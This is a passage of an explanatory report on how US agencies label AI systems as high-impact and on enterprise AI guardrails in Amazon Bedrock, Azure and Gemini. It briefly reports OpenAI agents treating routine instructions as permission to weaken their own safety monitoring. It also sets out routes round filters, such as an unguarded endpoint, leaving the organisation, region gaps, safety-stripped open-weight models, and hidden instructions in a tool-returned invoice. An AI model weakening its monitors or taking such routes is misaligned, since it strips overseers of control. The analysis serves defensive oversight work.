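When an agency decides that a system isn't high-impact, it may be correcting a mistake or avoiding the safeguards. The Oak Ridge change looks like a correction, because Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and most uses of such a product don't significantly affect anyone's rights. Applying the same safeguards to it as to a tool that scores immigrants would waste effort.

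The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, thinks agencies have often made this kind of mistake. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* describes them as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. In August, OPM's director advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that several common uses are generally not high-impact. These include screening résumés and summarising candidates, provided that an official reviews the underlying documents and makes an independent decision. The advice is OPM's own view, developed in consultation with OMB, and agencies remain responsible for their findings.

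Critics worry about tools that influence a decision without formally making it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that a candidate summary could strongly affect who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). An official who has one afternoon to read 400 applications may well rely on the summaries, whatever the procedure requires.

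HHS provides the strongest grounds for suspicion. It labeled only two of its nearly 450 listed uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* None of the four uses it had flagged in 2024 kept the label. One of them, a tool HHS has not yet deployed, would make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. HHS no longer lists it as even presumed high-impact.

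Another of the four suggests a third explanation, that the tool itself changed. In 2024 HHS described a tool that read reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which to handle first. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete. The inventory doesn't show whether HHS removed the recommendations or changed only the description. The new label may be right if HHS removed them, since that would make the tool less risky, but it is misleading if only the description changed.

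Much of the dispute concerns the words "principal basis". Under Vought's memo, AI can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but it can also form part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many harmless search tools, which would give agencies better grounds to complain about the burden.

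Agencies began reading the "principal basis" test narrowly before the present administration. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised Homeland Security for doing so under M-24-10, which used the same phrase.

### What would separate the two explanations

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 gained the label. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

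The 32 downgrades and eight upgrades don't show whether agencies used the change of rules to remove most AI from the category. Brookings reports that the 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so the new wording may have justified some of the downgrades. But 85% of the labels stayed the same, which suggests that agencies didn't use the change that way.

The timing of the April changes is also weak evidence of avoidance. An agency trying to avoid the safeguards would relabel its systems just before the deadline, but so would a careful agency that hadn't looked closely at its labels until it had to act on them.

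Better evidence would come from records that most inventories don't contain:

| Record | If the agency is correcting labels | If it is avoiding safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| State of the safeguards when the label changed | Finished about as often as for other uses | Mostly unfinished |
| Description of the tool before and after | Same function with a better explanation, or a real change in function | New wording for the same function |
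| Case files | Officials' reasons refer to the original documents | Officials' reasons repeat the AI's |
| Later review | An outside reviewer usually agrees | An outside reviewer often disagrees |

The evidence from Homeland Security for the first explanation, avoidance, is mixed. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called CBP's change to the traveller tool possibly the most troubling in the inventory because the agency "deleted the evidence" of its work. The deletion is hard to defend. But if CBP had already done the work, it had less to gain from changing the label, although it would still escape continuing duties such as monitoring. ICE's licence plate tool fits the avoidance explanation better, because its safeguards were unfinished when ICE moved it back to a pilot.

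Case files would be the most direct evidence of whether the official's own judgement justified the decision in practice, which is the test in Kupor's memo. Under the memo, the agency should treat the use as high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record, or if their written reasons merely restate the AI's.

Counting how often officials agree with the AI wouldn't be enough, just as override rates didn't show whether nurses were right. An agency could instead put deliberate errors into some summaries during a trial and see how many the officials catch.

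Written reasons are less useful if agencies can copy them. FedScoop reported that HHS's justifications were about two sentences long, and the two for its child welfare tools used nearly the same words. Kupor's memo includes an appendix of model wording for determinations, which should help officials who have thought about the question but will also make it easier to write a determination without doing so. Requiring agencies to certify these findings every year, as they must for waivers, would at least make someone look at each system again.

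Outside reviews of these findings appear to be rare, but the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) published one in September 2026. The SBA had told the public little about its AI. GAO found that the agency didn't publish its first inventory of AI uses until March 2026 and couldn't explain the delay. The inventory listed no high-impact uses.

It also left out a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, for which the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January. Managers told the inspector general that the use wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed. M-25-21 presumes fraud detection in government services to be high-impact.

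A properly certified pilot would have been exempt from the safeguards, but it would still have belonged in the inventory. The SBA accepted recommendations to gather information on all its AI uses and to develop a better process for identifying high-impact ones. The inspector general will close the recommendations once the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

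## Amazon's organisation-wide AI guardrails and filters that customers can turn down

OMB has to rely on federal agencies to apply its safeguards and describe them accurately. A company has firmer control over AI applications that run on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service offering models from many developers. In April 2026, Amazon released organisation-wide guardrails that prevent a department from switching off head office's filter in its own settings. Google's Model Armor allows a project to switch off the central filter this way.

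### One request through Bedrock

Suppose the insurer from the first example gives each department its own AWS account and groups the accounts into an organisation. Head office runs the management account, which controls the others, and writes the guardrail there. It saves a numbered version that the departments can't edit. It then writes a policy naming that version and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes.

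A claims adjuster now asks the department's assistant to summarise an accident report. Bedrock checks the prompt against head office's guardrail, any guardrail the department has set for its account, and any specified in the application's request. AWS says that all three apply and that the strictest control takes precedence. If head office's guardrail blocks descriptions of serious injuries and the department's allows them, Bedrock blocks the report. Bedrock checks the model's answers in the same way.

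| Change | Can a department's administrator make it? |
|---|---|
| Edit or delete head office's guardrail | No |
| Detach the policy or exempt a model from it | No, unless head office has delegated that power to the department's account |
| Add another guardrail | Yes, but it can only make the checks stricter |
| Choose which parts of a prompt the guardrail checks | Only if head office's policy allows it |
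| Take the account out of the organisation | Yes, unless head office has blocked this |

The claims department therefore can't fix the filter itself. It has to ask head office to attach a different policy to its account, in effect a waiver. But the policy format in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* has no field for a reason or an expiry date, so head office would have to record those somewhere else and remember to end the waiver.

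The guardrail's checks also count towards the department's usage limits on Bedrock. A busy department could reach those limits because of a policy it didn't choose, which gives it another reason to want an exemption.

### Gaps that head office can create

Head office can exempt particular models, and a model on both the "included" and "excluded" lists is exempt. Embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search, need an exemption because guardrails don't support them. In the preview version, calling one under an enforced guardrail returned an error. AWS's sample policy exempts two embedding models. Exempting a chat model would be riskier, because any department with access to it could use it without head office's filter.

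The policy also sets how much of each prompt the guardrail checks. The default setting, "comprehensive", checks everything. "Selective" checks only the text that the application marks, which saves work when an application combines vetted documents with messages from the public. If the application marks nothing, selective checking still covers the whole conversation but skips the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

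AWS's sample policy uses selective checking for system prompts, so an administrator who copied it would leave any unmarked system prompt unchecked. The preview documentation had a similar problem, because its instructions were to ignore the departments' marks but its sample code applied them. The risk is probably modest where developers write every system prompt by hand, but greater where an application inserts customers' documents into the prompt.

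Larger organisations may have several layers of policy. AWS's *Inheritance operators* explains that a policy attached lower down can, by default, overwrite settings inherited from above. An ordinary department can't attach one, but an administrator with delegated powers could loosen the rules for a whole division. Head office can lock its settings, but it has to write that part of the policy by hand because the visual editor doesn't offer the option.

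If the central policy contains an incorrect guardrail identifier, all Bedrock calls from the accounts it covers fail. That is safer than letting them through unfiltered, but it would interrupt every department at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file did to its customers. AWS recommends attaching a policy to a few accounts first. Its launch announcement also lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" as a possible result of a bad identifier, so head office may not notice every mistake.

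### Ways round the guardrail

Only the management account, or an account with delegated powers, can detach a policy. A department could instead take its whole account out of the organisation, unless head office forbids it. According to AWS's *LeaveOrganization*, the account would need its own support plan, contact details and payment method, and a newly created account has to wait at least four days. AWS logs the departure in the management account's history.

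Bedrock itself may offer a less visible way around the guardrails. It has two endpoints, the web addresses to which applications send requests. bedrock-runtime supports guardrails. The other, bedrock-mantle, was introduced in December 2025 and still did not support them in late November 2026, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

In its launch announcement, AWS promised enforcement on "every model invocation with Amazon Bedrock", but the bedrock-mantle endpoint doesn't support guardrails. AWS's endpoint guide doesn't specify whether Bedrock rejects calls to that endpoint from an account under an enforced guardrail or lets them through unfiltered. If it lets them through, a developer could avoid the organisation's filter by changing the address and access key in an application.

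Many developers could have done so without meaning to avoid anything. In June 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommended bedrock-mantle for new applications. AWS also introduced a console whose code samples automatically use the bedrock-mantle address, while the guardrail settings stay in the older console. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* shows that AWS switched its recommendation to bedrock-runtime on 15 August, but existing applications didn't have to move.

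Head office can test whether its guardrail applies to bedrock-mantle in its own accounts by sending a prompt through that endpoint that the guardrail should block. Calls to the endpoint require a separate permission, which head office should be able to withhold from departments that don't need it. Head office can also see how much departments use the endpoint. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) announced traffic figures for bedrock-mantle in June, and since August customers have been able to break down its costs by user or team.

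AWS also divides its cloud into geographic regions, and head office needs a separate guardrail in each region where it wants enforcement. A policy that lists only a guardrail in Virginia doesn't cover a department that calls a model in Frankfurt.

The guardrail also can't check anything that never reaches Bedrock, such as a call to another company's model or a model running on the department's own server. Suppose the insurer has 40 AI applications, of which 30 use bedrock-runtime, six use bedrock-mantle and four call another company's model directly. If Bedrock lets the bedrock-mantle calls through unfiltered, the guardrail covers only 30 of the 40 applications, or 75%, even though head office has attached its policy to every department's account.

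Bedrock also misses some harmful content in the calls it does check. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, so at best about one harmful item in eight gets through.

### Filters that a vendor lets its customers weaken

Amazon's system gives a head office power over its own departments, whereas a vendor setting rules for independent customers usually leaves them more choice. Microsoft's filters for OpenAI models on Azure, for example, rate text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe or as low, medium or high severity. By default, they block medium- and high-severity text in both prompts and answers. Any customer can loosen a filter to block only high-severity text, but turning it off requires Microsoft's approval.

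This resembles the soft and hard limits on an infusion pump. The claims department could try the looser setting at once and apply for approval only if the filter still blocked its files. Microsoft would have a record of the customers with the strongest reasons to remove a filter, and those with milder problems would avoid the paperwork. The system's effectiveness depends on how carefully Microsoft examines the applications, and Microsoft doesn't appear to publish how many it receives or approves.

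Google gives developers more freedom on the Gemini API, which their applications use to call its models. Developers can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, these filters are off by default, and developers who turn them on can turn them off again without approval. Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children.

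The inertia that helped keep Microsoft's login protection on would presumably keep most of these filters off. Even without them, the models' training makes them refuse many harmful requests, and an extra filter may add little for some applications. But a developer who leaves the defaults in place gets no adjustable filter from Google and one set to medium from Microsoft.

Google's filter settings are also harder for a head office to supervise. Developers set the Gemini filters in the requests their applications send, so one application can use different settings for different tasks. Head office would have to read a department's code or log its requests to find out which settings it has chosen.

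### Models that the deployer holds

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. The deployer can leave out any filter the developer recommends, and can also alter the model so that it refuses fewer requests. The developer normally doesn't learn of either change, and it can't restore the safeguards remotely.

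Some people publish their altered models, so a partial count is possible. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 online repositories of models modified to weaken their safeguards. The 20 modified models tested complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models. The top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads.

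These figures show that removing safeguards is common and often effective, but they don't measure how often safeguards are kept. Several repositories may hold the same altered model in different file formats, and a single download may serve thousands of people or never be run. The count omits models that companies alter privately, and nobody knows how many unaltered copies are in use. The concentration of downloads suggests that a hosting site could affect much of the supply by acting on a few publishers, although it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

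### What a checkpoint misses when agents act

Guardrails can also miss much of what AI agents read and do between the user's prompt and the final answer. When an application uses tools through Converse, one of Bedrock's main interfaces, a guardrail named in the request doesn't check what the model sends to the tools or what they return, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. For example, if an AI agent handling insurance claims uses a tool to open a repair invoice containing hidden instructions to approve the payment, the guardrail checks the adjuster's question and the agent's written reply, but not the invoice the tool returns.

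AWS has since added checks at that point. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that guardrails could check what an agent sends to tools, models and other agents through Amazon's gateway, as well as the results of its authorised actions. An agent that reaches a tool without using the gateway would presumably avoid those checks.

Checking every step still might not be enough. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a confidential database and emailing someone outside the company may each be harmless, but doing the first and then the second may leak the data. A filter on the email can catch a social security number, but it can't detect that a bland paragraph about a planned merger came from restricted files unless it has a record of what the agent read earlier. Data can also leak this way across two agents that each stay within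 their permissions.

Human approval doesn't fully solve this either. Kaptein and colleagues note that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a violation may already have happened by the time a reviewer sees the request. They propose giving the checking system the whole sequence of actions. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, built and tested such a system. Every action an agent proposes, such as a click on a screen or a call to another program, goes through a shared checkpoint before it takes effect. The checkpoint keeps a record of sensitive values from earlier in the session. If one agent reads payroll figures and another later tries to email them to a customer, the checkpoint can recognise the figures without relying on either agent to report where they came from.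 The central authority can also add a rule without changing any agents.

On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 2.0% of safe ones. On a separate set of 300 cases that its rules were meant to cover, it blocked 95.3% of attacks. These good results may not hold for kinds of harm that nobody has written a rule for.

A 2% false alarm rate could also cause a lot of trouble. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. At the benchmark's rates, the checkpoint would stop about 97 of the unsafe actions and 1,958 safe ones, so only about one stop in 21 would be justified. If a typical task took 50 safe actions and the errors were independent, the checkpoint would interrupt 63% of tasks at least once. Staff might then approve everything without reading it, or ask for the checkpoint to be removed. The infusion pump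 studies suggest that correcting the rules would help more than telling staff to pay attention.

According to Chen and colleagues, the system's main limit is that it controls only actions that pass through the software connected to the checkpoint, and can trace sensitive data only if it detected the data arriving. If a fifth of unsafe actions bypassed that software, the share caught would fall from 97% to 77%, even though the checkpoint worked as well as before.

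Agents may also interfere with the controls. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An agent that can edit the checkpoint's settings is in effect a deployer with the right to detach. The central authority should therefore keep those settings, and the logs of changes to them, where agents can't alter them.

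### The figures nobody publishes

No major AI provider appears to publish coverage, retention or exemption rates for its safety controls. Microsoft has published such figures for its login defaults, which shows that a large vendor can collect and release them, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have published any for its AI filters.

A useful report on AI filters would contain at least the following:

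| Figure | What the provider would count | Detail needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Deployments and model calls that the control reaches, out of all those on the service | Separate figures for each endpoint and region |
| Retention | Customers who keep the default, loosen it or switch it off | How long each group has had the control |
| Exemptions | Requests approved, refused, renewed and expired | Broad reasons, and how long exemptions last |
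| Reclassification | Deployments and models that customers move outside the policy's scope | The original total, so that removals don't improve the rate |
| Operation in fact | Test prompts that the control handles correctly | Results for ordinary calls and for agents using tools |

Microsoft's login figures show why the provider should report each share by customer and by volume of use. They also show why it should separate customers who replaced the control with a stricter one from those who removed it without replacing it. The provider might have to ask customers which they did.

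Providers have some reasons to keep data on filter removals private. A high removal rate could embarrass a company whose filter was merely unsuited to specialised work, and naming the customers without filters could help attackers choose targets. Publishing only totals for large groups of customers would avoid identifying targets. The embarrassment is harder to avoid, but publishing the reasons for exemptions would help readers distinguish a badly designed filter from careless customers.

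A provider can't see what its customers do on other services, so its coverage figure will always be incomplete. The insurer's head office can more easily find the four applications that call another company's model, for instance by checking its bills and network traffic. It could then work out its own adherence, but would have no published industry figure for comparison.
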